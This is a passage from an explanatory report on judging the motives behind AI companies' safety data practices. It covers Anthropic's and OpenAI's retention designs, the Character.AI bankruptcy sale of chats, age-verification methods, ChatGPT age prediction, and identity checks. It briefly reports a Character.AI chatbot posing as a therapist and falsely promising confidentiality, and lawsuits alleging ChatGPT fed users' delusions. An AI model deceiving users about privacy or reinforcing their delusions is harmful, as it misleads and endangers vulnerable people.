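| How long? | 30 days, or longer for flagged data and legal duties | Long enough to compare related interactions | A rolling window |
| Who holds it? | Anthropic or a cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
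| Who can read it? | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in some cases | Automated systems and the customer | Automated systems and the customer |
| Can the provider train models on it? | Not without permission | Not without permission | No |

In both new designs, software still reads the conversations. ZDR used to mean that the provider kept no record, but customers may now have to keep one themselves for the provider's detector to examine. The Stack pointed out that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

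The companies also differ in who receives the alert. If a thief is using a bank's stolen login, sending the alert to the bank works well, because the bank is the victim and wants to stop the attack. It works less well if the customer's managers are behind the misuse. OpenAI learns at least the type and severity of the problem and can suspend the account. An attack spread across several customers could also be harder to spot when each customer's conversations are stored separately.

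By late November, both companies had delivered part of what they had announced. OpenAI had promised a rollout and a technical white paper in September. In its developer documentation, OpenAI now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an available setting, cites the white paper and requires customers who use the setting to configure their own storage.

In the same documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. Under one alternative, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff cannot review the content unless the law requires it. Under another, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content flagged by its classifiers and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI's promise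 of ZDR is therefore also conditional, but OpenAI can make exceptions for individual customers instead of for everyone who uses a model.

Pogorelec reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) that Anthropic had started a public beta of EFS on its own platform and through Amazon and Google, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry. When EFS finds a threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can retrieve and that contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies of the data once it has moved to the customer's storage, and that nobody uses the data to train models or classifiers.

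### Why Anthropic wanted the data

The most obvious commercial reason for an AI company to keep prompts is to train on them. Anthropic denied this motive in September, writing that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would. Forrester's guide had already listed the exclusion of training among the terms of the June rule, so this was not a new promise made to calm angry customers. A company that planned to train on the data could have made the same promise, but it would have risked lawsuits from banks and law firms that can afford to sue.

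The scope of the rule is better evidence. Anthropic already kept conversations from consumer accounts and from businesses without ZDR. The June rule added only ZDR customers' conversations with the most capable models. If Anthropic had wanted this data for training, it would have had little reason to leave out the older models. That argument gets weaker over time, because each new generation is added to the list, which had six models by 9 November, and customers tend to move to newer models.

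Lost sales also count against a revenue motive. The rule discouraged some of the customers with the most money to spend, including banks and healthcare companies. If Anthropic had cared only about income from these customers, it would have done better to let them keep ZDR. But a loss is evidence of sincerity only if the company expected it, and Anthropic may have expected customers to complain but accept the rule to get a better model. It has not published how many sales it lost.

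Fear of blame could also explain the rule. If criminals used Claude to attack a hospital, Anthropic would want to show that it had been looking for such attacks, and it would need records to find out what had happened. Concern for the hospital would lead to much the same rule, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from the rule's design.

OpenAI previewed its alternative design ten weeks after the June rule took effect, and Anthropic announced its own two weeks later. Critics can reasonably ask whether Anthropic ever needed to hold the data itself, and why it didn't offer customer-controlled storage from the start.

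EFS may not have been ready in June. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, and the public beta arrived about 24 weeks after the June rule. In June, the company could have released Fable 5 with retention, released it to ZDR customers with weaker monitoring, or made those customers wait. Retention was necessary for the monitoring at that point only because Anthropic chose to sell the model to ZDR customers before the less intrusive system existed. Anthropic probably chose that date for commercial reasons, even if its reasons for the monitoring were sincere.

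While customers waited for EFS, Anthropic made an arrangement that is harder to reconcile with its original argument. From September, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR, and it later added Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the arrangement as a temporary one for customers' internal business applications. Checks on individual requests continue, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. But for these customers, Anthropic no longer did the monitoring across stored requests that it had called necessary in June.

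Known companies that use the model internally may be less likely to misuse it than strangers, so the risk of exempting them may have been small. But the exemption still gave up some protection, because a thief can steal the login of even a well-run bank, and Anthropic had named stolen credentials as one of the problems that retention helped to detect.

The timing points to commercial pressure. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the exemption on the same day as Fable 5.1 and a 75% cut in the price of reusing text that Claude had already processed. Anthropic presented the changes as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. OpenAI had just offered the same customers a way to keep ZDR. It noted in its announcement that "some recent frontier-model deployments" required customers to let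 the provider retain sensitive content, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's rule.

The but-for arithmetic shows how a sincere company could behave this way. Suppose Anthropic valued the extra protection at 10, and the rule cost it 8 in lost business in June. It would keep the rule. If a competitor's offer then raised the cost to 12, Anthropic would drop the rule, even though it cared about safety as much as before. Commercial motives can also weaken sincere safeguards, so an outsider who looks only for hidden profit in new restrictions will miss cases where a company relaxes one to keep its customers.

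OpenAI's design protects customers' data better than the June rule did, but it also gave OpenAI something to offer Anthropic's unhappy customers, so OpenAI's motives deserve the same scrutiny. OpenAI announced the system while only early customers were testing it and before publishing the technical details. This suggests that it wanted to reach Anthropic's customers soon, but an early announcement also helps businesses plan ahead, which is the reason OpenAI gave.

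Consumers did not get these choices. The June rule changed nothing for people on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and ZDR never applied to them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. When a lawyer asks Claude about a case at work, the firm may control the stored conversation, but when the same lawyer asks about a divorce at home on a consumer plan, Anthropic keeps it.

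Practical reasons explain part of this difference. Most people don't have a corporate cloud account or a security team that could investigate an alert, and a provider knows less about an anonymous subscriber than about a bank. But EFS treats customer storage and fully automated review as separate options, and a ban on staff reading conversations doesn't require the user to own storage. Bargaining power probably explains some of the gap. Anthropic discussed its design with a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, and one subscriber who cancels a Pro plan has no comparable influence.

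### Character.AI's chats go up for sale

Who holds the data also determines what happens to it if the company fails. Character.AI is a service on which people talk to AI characters, some invented and some posing as therapists or doctors. Character Technologies, the company that runs it, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that it wanted to sell or license all or substantially all of its assets.

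According to California's attorney general, those assets included account information, chat histories and internet addresses from more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to people registered as minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarises the attorney general's statement, also mentions risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

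The risk scores are the clearest example of safety data in the sale. A new owner who wanted to protect users would need them, because without them it would have to start again with people the service had already identified as a concern. But an owner who wanted to find vulnerable customers could use the same scores. Even if Character.AI created them only to keep people safe, that intention would not bind a buyer.

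Its promises may not bind a buyer either. The company told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information, according to the attorneys general. Jones recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026) that one chatbot posing as a therapist told testers that whatever they shared "stays just between you and me". But the company argued in court that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. Smalley reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) that the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats.

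Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026) that these included effective age checks, a ban on training models on chats beyond what users had agreed to, and advertising opt-outs that apply to the whole account. The company's first sale contract template contained none of the nine, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

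On 16 November, the company signed a contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware that month. The contract added statements by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors, but they expired when the sale closed. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) found no commitment by the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also called for a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026) noted that the assets included Character.AI's accounts with advertising networks.

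None of this shows that the buyer plans to exploit the chats. Anyone running the service needs the chat histories, because users expect to continue their conversations. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company said that it was not selling user data to a data buyer and that it was committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million.

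The cash part of the bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about $1.30 for each of the roughly 19 million US accounts not registered to minors, but the money also pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models, so the chats' value can't be worked out from the price.

The states have obtained some protection. In late October, the judge encouraged the company to consider a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect users, but did not require one. Nguyen reported in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), for Oregon's Department of Justice, that the judge had ordered the appointment by 18 November. The company now says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or the associated data, to Smirks and Pangs.

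That exclusion depends on knowing who is under 18. The states' count of 2.1 million covers accounts whose users said they were minors, and the states suspect that Character.AI has recorded other children as adults. The exclusion may also fail to remove what the models learned from children's chats. Character.AI says it trains its models on users' interactions, and the models are part of the sale. On 20 November, the states asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy models built from improperly obtained data. One case involved Kurbo, a programme that had collected information from children under 13.

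An AI provider that deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days would have only about a month of them to sell in a bankruptcy, plus any flagged ones it had kept longer. If a bank keeps its logs in its own cloud account, the provider would have no copy to sell. Short retention and customer custody therefore protect people even from a new owner who has made them no promises, whereas a privacy policy may allow their data to be transferred.

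The court had not approved the Character.AI sale by 5 December. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. By late November, 42 attorneys general had asked him to reject it. He could also approve it with the states' conditions, but the November contract required an order that imposed no obligations on the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, without its agreement. Adding the conditions could therefore give the buyer a reason to withdraw.

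## Whether a check needing less data would do

A company that deletes data early has less of it to misuse or lose, but it could also have asked for less in the first place. Suppose the company behind the invented video and messaging app wants to keep children out of its adult chat rooms. It only needs to know whether each user is 18 or over, but it asks for a passport. An outsider can then ask why it needs the other details in the passport.

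### The necessity test

The necessity test has four steps:

1. Name the harm that the check should prevent.
2. Decide how much protection that harm calls for.
3. Find the least data that gives that much protection.
4. Compare this with what the company collects, and ask what the surplus is for.

The GDPR contains a similar rule, called data minimisation, which limits personal data to what a company needs for its stated purposes.

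The harm in the app's case is that children enter rooms meant for adults. To prevent this, the app needs only a yes or no answer to whether a user is an adult, but it collects much more.

| What the app collects | How it helps keep out under-18s | What else it could be good for |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Shows whether the user is 18, though the exact date is more than the app needs | Age-targeted ads |
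| Passport photo and selfie | Show that the passport belongs to the person holding it | Recognising the same face on other accounts |
| Passport number | Helps detect stolen or forged passports | Linking records across services |
| Full name | Does not help | Fuller customer records |

A company can collect only the data it needs and still keep some of it too long. The app needs the selfie for the minute or so it takes to compare two faces, and after that it needs only the result.

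Whether less data would do depends heavily on how the company describes the harm. A yes-or-no age check can't stop banned adults from coming back, so a company that also wants to do that needs some way to recognise individual people. A company that gives its purpose as "trust and safety" can justify almost any request. Outsiders should judge the check against the harm the company named when it asked for the data, because the company can always name another one later.

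The main objection to the test is that checks needing less data are often easier to evade. A 13-year-old can type a false date of birth in seconds, but will find it much harder to produce an adult's passport and a matching face. Suppose 1,000 children try to get into the adult rooms, and 900 succeed if the app only asks their age, 150 if it estimates age from a selfie, and 20 if it checks passports. The selfie is enough if the app has to keep out 80% of them, but only the passport check is enough if it has to keep out 95%. People can reasonably disagree about which standard is right, so a company that asks for passports may simply have chosen the stricter one.

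The data a company keeps after a check is better evidence of its motive than the data it requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of safety-driven companies and 80% of revenue-driven ones would ask for a passport. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, which is very weak evidence. If 10% and 40% would keep the passport image for a year afterwards, the ratio is 0.25. A company worried about evasion has good reason to ask for a passport, but little reason to keep the image once the user has passed.

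### Ways to check someone's age

A document check gives an exact age if the document is genuine and belongs to the user, but it shuts out adults who have no document. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* describes document checks as somewhat more established than facial estimation.

Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. A program estimates the person's age without knowing who they are, and the company can delete the picture straight away. The estimates are rough. In Australia's official age assurance trial, face-scanning tools were accurate to within 18 months 85% of the time, according to Particle News' *Australia's age assurance trial finds tech viable*. In tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, the best programs were off by about three years on average on visa photographs.

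Errors of that size matter most near the age limit. Suppose a program's estimates are right on average, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three years. If an app admits everyone the program estimates to be 18 or over, about 25% of 16-year-olds get in. Raising the cutoff to 21 reduces that to about 5%, but it also turns away 63% of 20-year-olds and 9% of 25-year-olds. Those adults need another way to prove their age, usually a document. An app that uses facial estimation to avoid collecting passports will probably still collect many from young adults.

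Age inference requires the company to analyse everyone's behaviour, including that of adults who would have been happy to prove their age once. It looks like the least intrusive method because it uses data the service already has. A new account provides little data for the inference.

A cryptographic proof of age can tell a website that someone is over 18 and nothing else:

1. An issuer, such as a government agency or a bank, checks the person's date of birth.
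2. The issuer signs a digital statement that the holder is over 18, and the person's phone stores it.
3. A website asks for proof of age.
4. The phone sends the proof, and the website checks the issuer's signature.

If the phone sent the same signed statement every time, two websites could compare records and see that they had the same visitor. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of statements that each work once. Another solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves the phone holds a valid signature without revealing the signature.

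The cryptography almost never fails, but an adult can still unlock a phone for a child. The privacy protection makes this harder to catch, because a website can't tell that one adult has supplied 500 proofs if each looks unrelated to the last. Somebody also has to check a document at the start, although the issuer may already hold the person's records.

The European Commission published its first design for an EU age-verification app of this kind in July 2025, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first countries to pilot it. EU law also requires member states to offer digital identity wallets, which can hold the same sort of proof of age, by the end of 2026. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors recommend a "double-blind" method, in which the platform learns only that the user is old enough and the issuer doesn't learn which platform asked.

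In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) proposes that phones and computers let parents set a "trustworthy child flag". Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child, so chatbots would not need to collect any more personal data. This would protect only children whose parents set the flag, and a child using an old, unflagged phone would be treated as an adult.

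| Method | Data the service needs | Main errors | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | Document image, usually a selfie | Borrowed or forged documents, adults without one | Widespread |
| Facial estimation | A selfie | Often wrong by a year or more, which matters most near the age limit | Widespread |
| Inference | Records of behaviour over time | Depends on the service, worst for new accounts | Used by YouTube and ChatGPT, among others |
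| Cryptographic proof | Proof that the user is old enough | Adults who lend their phones | EU pilots, with national wallets due by the end of the year |
| Child flag on the device | A signal that the user is a child | Parents who never set it | A proposal |

The availability of a check that needs less data affects what an outsider can conclude. A company that demanded passports in 2024 could say that nothing else was both reliable and private. If its users can get a working proof-of-age app and the company still insists on passports, it will need a better explanation. A company with users on five continents can reasonably say that one region's app doesn't solve its problem, but it could accept the app in that region.

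### What Australia's trial found about surplus data

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial examined more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. *Part A*, the trial's main report from 2025, gives mostly favourable headline findings on data handling, including "robust, appropriate and secure data handling practices". The trial also found that vendors might be keeping data unnecessarily, apparently because they expected regulators to want it one day.

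Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible* quotes a passage from the preliminary findings of Australia's age-check trial about vendors that were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. According to the findings, this could lead to "unnecessary and disproportionate collection and retention of data". *New report tests digital age checks in Australia*, a summary of the final report by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, quotes the report's finding of "concerning evidence" that vendors were "over-anticipating the eventual needs of regulators". The firm also reminds clients that under Australia's Privacy Act, an age check may collect only what is reasonably necessary for its aim.

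Critics doubted that the vendors had any legal reason to keep the data. A coroner can order a company to produce documents, but Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, wrote in *Preliminary findings of the Australian Government's Age Assurance Technology Trial* that it had never heard of a duty to keep personal data in case a coroner asked. It called the stored data a honeypot, meaning a collection valuable enough to attract thieves, and said vendors might use it for something unrelated.

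The trial is an example of surplus data without an obvious commercial motive. A vendor whose customer might have to defend an age check in court has a reason to keep proof that the check happened. Fear of legal trouble can lead a vendor to store as much unnecessary data as a plan to sell it would. The vendors could have met much of this need with less data. A record that user 48213 passed a document check at 14:05 on a certain day would help show that the check took place, without including anyone's face.

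The 2025 breach at 5CA, Discord's vendor, shows the risk of keeping such a database. It exposed images of documents that 5CA was using to review users' appeals against decisions about their age. The users had sent these documents because they believed a check that needed less data had got their age wrong. The appeals process is therefore part of the check, and an outsider who reads only about the automatic part will underestimate how much data the company collects and how many places hold it.

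The necessity test also has to include the harm from a breach. If two checks keep out about the same number of children, but one leaves tens of thousands of passports with a contractor, the company has to count the harm from losing the passports as well as from missing a few more children. For that reason alone, a company that cares about safety should prefer the check that collects less data.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

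OpenAI rolled out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may use the general topics a person discusses, how and when they use the account, including the times of day, and how long the account has existed. The age the user gave at sign-up also counts. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* says "age prediction" is a new name for what the industry calls age inference.

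Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed accounts that appear to belong to under-18s in ChatGPT for Teens, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). An adult placed there by mistake can keep the restrictions or prove their age through Persona, an American company that also runs checks for Roblox, Substack and Reddit. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or, as in Italy, both. Teenagers in Italy are unlikely to need more protection than teenagers in France, so the extra document probably has more to do with Italian regulators than with the risk of harm.

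Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days of the check. OpenAI says it never receives either one and instead receives "your date of birth or an age prediction". Users may cover the number on their document before uploading it, so an age check evidently doesn't need the passport number in the invented app's table.

The date of birth is harder to justify. To decide which version of ChatGPT someone should get, OpenAI needs to know whether they are at least 18. The date also tells OpenAI when to lift the restrictions on a 16-year-old, but it adds nothing to the protection when the user is 40. In January, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that Persona passed back only a yes or no. Either OpenAI now collects more, or its help page now describes more precisely what it always collected. OpenAI already asks for an age at sign-up, so it may gain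 little beyond confirmation that the date it had is true. A verified age is worth more than a claimed one to anybody selling age-restricted products, but a company would also want it as evidence in court.

The prediction itself raises a different problem, because it analyzes adults who never needed checking. Biometric Update argues that the system collects ever more data about how people use ChatGPT, supposedly to protect young people, and that the data is also useful for improving the model. OpenAI does say that it uses what it learns to refine "the model over time", but that passage is about the age-prediction model. Making an age check more accurate serves the same purpose as the check, so this isn't scope creep.

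Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account. Some people will prefer to submit one selfie, which is deleted within a week, rather than have a system keep estimating their age from their conversations. Others will prefer the estimates. Only some accounts can use the verification page, but other users can email OpenAI to object.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 plan, *Building towards age prediction*, that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. On that view, collecting some extra data is acceptable, but only if the system identifies more teenagers as a result.

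### How accurate the prediction is

OpenAI gives no accuracy figures in its announcement or on its help page. The only numbers come from the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Next Web (2026) put the error rate in internal testing at roughly 10%, apparently across users of all ages.

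With about 100 million underage users a week, a 12% error rate would put about 12 million minors in the adult version. The true number could be smaller, because teenagers who give their real age get the protections whatever the system predicts, and it isn't clear whether the 12% includes them.

Wrongly flagging adults as minors affects more people than missing minors does, since most users are adults. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September. Suppose 900 million of them are adults and the system wrongly flags 5% of those, an invented figure. It would then place 45 million adults in ChatGPT for Teens alongside the 88 million minors it had caught, and about a third of the people there would be adults. If OpenAI made the system stricter to catch the remaining minors, more adults would have to choose between the restrictions and a selfie, and Persona would collect more data.

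Adults began complaining early on. TechRadar reported that the system could catch even some long-standing subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, and quoted a Reddit user who called it a "great way to force people to upload selfies". Collecting selfies isn't a very convincing motive, because OpenAI doesn't get them, Persona soon deletes them, and every annoyed subscriber might cancel.

The most detailed outside test found the opposite failure. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, writing about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into the teen version, even after the testers wrote that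 they were 13, though it did take their age into account in its answers. One reply quoted in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) includes a sentence that begins "At 13".

The test has limits. The accounts were only days old, and account age is one of the signals. A few test accounts can't give an error rate for a service with a billion users, and all the testing took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to the American nonprofit Common Sense Media. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* states that part of the institute's money comes from companies whose products it assesses, though the institute says it has full editorial independence.

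Still, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to use the safer version whenever it is unsure of someone's age. It ought to have been unsure about a week-old account whose owner kept mentioning middle school. The result also bears on whether the check needs as much data as it uses. A user who writes "I'm 13" has supplied the most useful fact about their age, and OpenAI could act on it without studying what time they log in. Such statements can mislead, since people joke, write fiction and ask questions for their children. But mentions of locker combinations and homework can mislead for the same reasons, and OpenAI already uses general topics as a signal.

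Fowler wants OpenAI either to identify teenagers much faster or to require stronger age checks before it lets people in. Stronger checks would require a selfie or document from far more people, most of them adults. Ambrose advises against requiring age checks for every chatbot user. They disagree mostly about how much protection the harm calls for, which is the second step of the necessity test, and not about OpenAI's motives.

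### Ads and the adult mode

Age prediction probably costs OpenAI little ad revenue, even though OpenAI withholds ads from accounts it judges to be under 18. Teenagers who give their real age wouldn't see ads even without the prediction, and Plus and Pro subscribers don't see any, so OpenAI loses money only when the system reclassifies free or Go users who claimed to be adults. The institute's test suggests this is rare. The testers saw no ads on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which is consistent with OpenAI's promise to withhold them. But that promise appears in help articles, and the institute found no binding commitment in OpenAI's legal documents.

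Age categories can also bring in money. OpenAI limits ads for mature content to "eligible logged-in users", and it could hardly identify them without some idea of their age. It began testing ads 20 days after announcing the rollout of age prediction. Few big advertisers would want to appear in a 12-year-old's chats, so separating adults from children makes ChatGPT easier to sell to them. OpenAI may have to give up some teenage viewers to have an ad business at all.

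The planned adult mode gives OpenAI a clearer commercial motive for age prediction. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. He suggested this would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI could not safely launch the mode without a way to keep minors out. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* called age verification a necessary first step, and OpenAI wrote that age prediction lets it "treat adults like adults".

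OpenAI has not launched the adult mode. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it in January 2026, and in early March the company postponed the launch planned for the first quarter. Later that month it paused the project indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI first wanted research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that there was still no launch date, and ChatGPT continued to refuse erotic requests.

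OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for the delay. The error rate counted against the launch, and investors thought the mode offered too little reward for the risk.

The delay is more useful as a rough test of whether OpenAI would have built age prediction without the adult mode. If OpenAI had built the system mainly to sell erotica, it would have had less reason to keep working on it after March, but in August it built ChatGPT for Teens around it. The adult mode may still have helped the project get approval in 2025, and OpenAI could revive that mode, but it has evidently had other reasons for the system.

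Fear of legal trouble may well be a motive for OpenAI's age system. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fed users' delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. Such lawsuits give OpenAI a reason to have an age system, whether or not it works well. The institute notes that OpenAI has not published data on individual features that would let a parent or school check its claims. If the system's error rates were low, publishing them would do OpenAI little harm.

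Concern for teenagers and fear of lawsuits both explain the prediction and the automatic restrictions, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Given the ad rules, commercial motives likely contributed too, though they probably weren't decisive. The date of birth is the only data that protecting teenagers doesn't fully explain.

The January complaints suggest that the system was too strict, and the September test suggests that it was too lenient. Both could be ordinary errors of a system whose setting hasn't changed. But a looser setting would annoy fewer subscribers and leave more accounts open to ads, and without published error rates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company has changed it.

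### Identity checks on Claude

Anthropic also uses Persona, but to check who someone is, which takes more data than checking their age. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify themselves when they try to use "certain capabilities", as part of routine "platform integrity checks", or under other safety and compliance measures. They need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

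These triggers are too vague for the first step of the necessity test. Several harms could be behind them, and each would need different data:

- To stop a banned user from coming back, Anthropic has to recognise the same person twice. It could do much of this with a code derived from the document, without keeping a name.
- To keep out minors, it needs to know only that the user is old enough.
- To obey sanctions law, it may need a name and a country.
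- To give someone access to a model that can help with cyberattacks, it may well need to know exactly who they are, so that it can hold them responsible.

A full identity check covers all four, but for the first two it collects more than Anthropic needs. Anthropic says it asks for "the minimum information required to verify your identity". That may be true, but the dispute is over whether Anthropic needs to know the user's identity.

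The list of acceptable documents also sets a minimum on what a user must reveal. Anthropic refuses digital and mobile IDs, including mobile driver's licences, some of which can show a single fact and hide the rest. It also refuses screenshots and scans, so the most likely reason for the rule is that a physical card in front of a camera is harder to fake. The objection about evasion has some force here, because a person who wants a powerful model for an attack will try harder to get around the check than a teenager who wants an uncensored chatbot.

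Custody is better defined. Persona collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when it needs to, for example during an appeal, but doesn't copy or store the images itself. That is a sensible precaution after the Discord breach, because extra copies tend to be made during appeals. Anthropic remains the data controller, which means it decides how the data is used and how long Persona keeps it.

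Anthropic's help page doesn't say how long the identity documents are kept. OpenAI uses the same supplier, Persona, and promises deletion within seven days, so Persona can evidently delete documents quickly. Anthropic might need more time, since recognising a banned user months later requires a record. That would justify keeping a code or a name, but probably not a photograph of a passport. The omission is weak evidence of anything worse than an incomplete help page, but an outsider can't complete the test without knowing the retention period.

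Anthropic's description of its purposes isn't quite consistent either. Near the top of the page, Anthropic promises to use verification data only "to confirm who you are and not for any other purposes". Elsewhere it adds legal and safety obligations, and lets its partners use the data to prevent fraud. It also mentions preventing abuse and enforcing its usage policies in the opening lines, and a later section covers people whose accounts were banned after verification.

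The word "only" is too strong, even on a generous reading in which confirming identity is what Anthropic does with the data and the other items are its reasons for doing so. Fraud prevention can go further than confirming identity, for instance if a partner compares one person's document with documents from earlier fraud cases. A user who read just the first promise would have too narrow an idea of what might happen to their passport.

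None of the additional purposes is commercial. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on identity data and never shares it for marketing or advertising. It gives up little by promising not to share the data for advertising, since it doesn't depend on ads. Both statements are still better evidence than the general promise about confirming who someone is, because they are specific enough that a leaked contract or a former employee could prove them false. But they don't show whether Anthropic needs the passport at all, and the answer could differ between a person who wants help with a cyberattack tool and someone picked out by a routine check.

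## Opt-outs, exemptions and charges

Suppose a user of the invented video and messaging app thinks its fraud monitoring on payments collects too much. The settings have no option to turn off the monitoring or to stop the company from using the monitoring data to choose ads. A company that cared only about safety would have a good reason not to let users turn off the monitoring, but hardly any reason not to let them keep the data from being used for ads.

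### Two kinds of opt-out

Opting out of a protection ends the check for that user. If the user opts out only of a secondary use, the check continues, but the company may not use data from the check for anything else.

If users could opt out of fraud monitoring, fraudsters would be the most likely to do so. Suppose the app has 100,000 paying users, 100 of whom are fraudsters. If they could turn off monitoring, perhaps 10% of the honest users would do so for privacy, along with 95 of the fraudsters. The app would still be monitoring about 90% of its users, but only five of the 100 fraudsters.

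Now suppose the switch only stops the app from using monitoring data for ads. If all 100,000 users turn it on, the app loses some advertising revenue, but the detector still checks the same payments and can catch the same fraudsters.

Almost any company, whether driven by safety or revenue, would refuse to let users opt out of fraud monitoring, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Refusing an opt-out from advertising is more informative. If, hypothetically, 20% of safety-driven companies and 60% of revenue-driven ones would refuse, the likelihood ratio for safety over revenue is one third.

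The GDPR similarly treats marketing differently from fraud monitoring. Under Article 21, people can stop a company from using their data for direct marketing by objecting. They can also object to fraud monitoring that the company justifies by its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not need consent, but the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. American banking law lets customers stop a bank from sharing certain data with unrelated companies, but not from sharing it to prevent fraud. Where the law requires a marketing opt-out, outsiders can infer little about a company's motives from the fact that it offers one.

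Some secondary uses of data help a safety measure work. A fraud detector has to learn what normal payments look like, so a company has a legitimate reason to keep honest users' payments in the training data. That reason doesn't cover giving the payments to the advertising team. If one "product improvement" switch controls both uses, the company's reasons are harder to judge.

Parental controls complicate the rule because the person they protect is often the one most likely to opt out. A 14-year-old who wants to message strangers at midnight will turn off a limit on night-time messages, so it makes sense to let a parent control the setting. But a teenager with a violent parent has a good reason to opt out of activity reports, because the parent could use them to stop the teenager from seeking help.

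When OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, teenagers could unlink their account from a parent's, but OpenAI would notify the parent. In a single settings menu, parents could keep the content restrictions while excluding the teenager's conversations from model training. A company that says it can't separate a protection from other uses of the data would have to explain why OpenAI could.

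### Defaults

An opt-out that few people use costs a company very little. Suppose the app earns $2 per user each year from advertising that uses security phone numbers, and only 3% of users ever change the setting. If the advertising use is on by default, offering the opt-out costs the company 6 cents per user each year. If it is off by default and the same 3% turn it on, the company gives up $1.94 per user. By the reasoning about costly safeguards, turning it off by default is much better evidence that the company cares about limiting the use of safety data.

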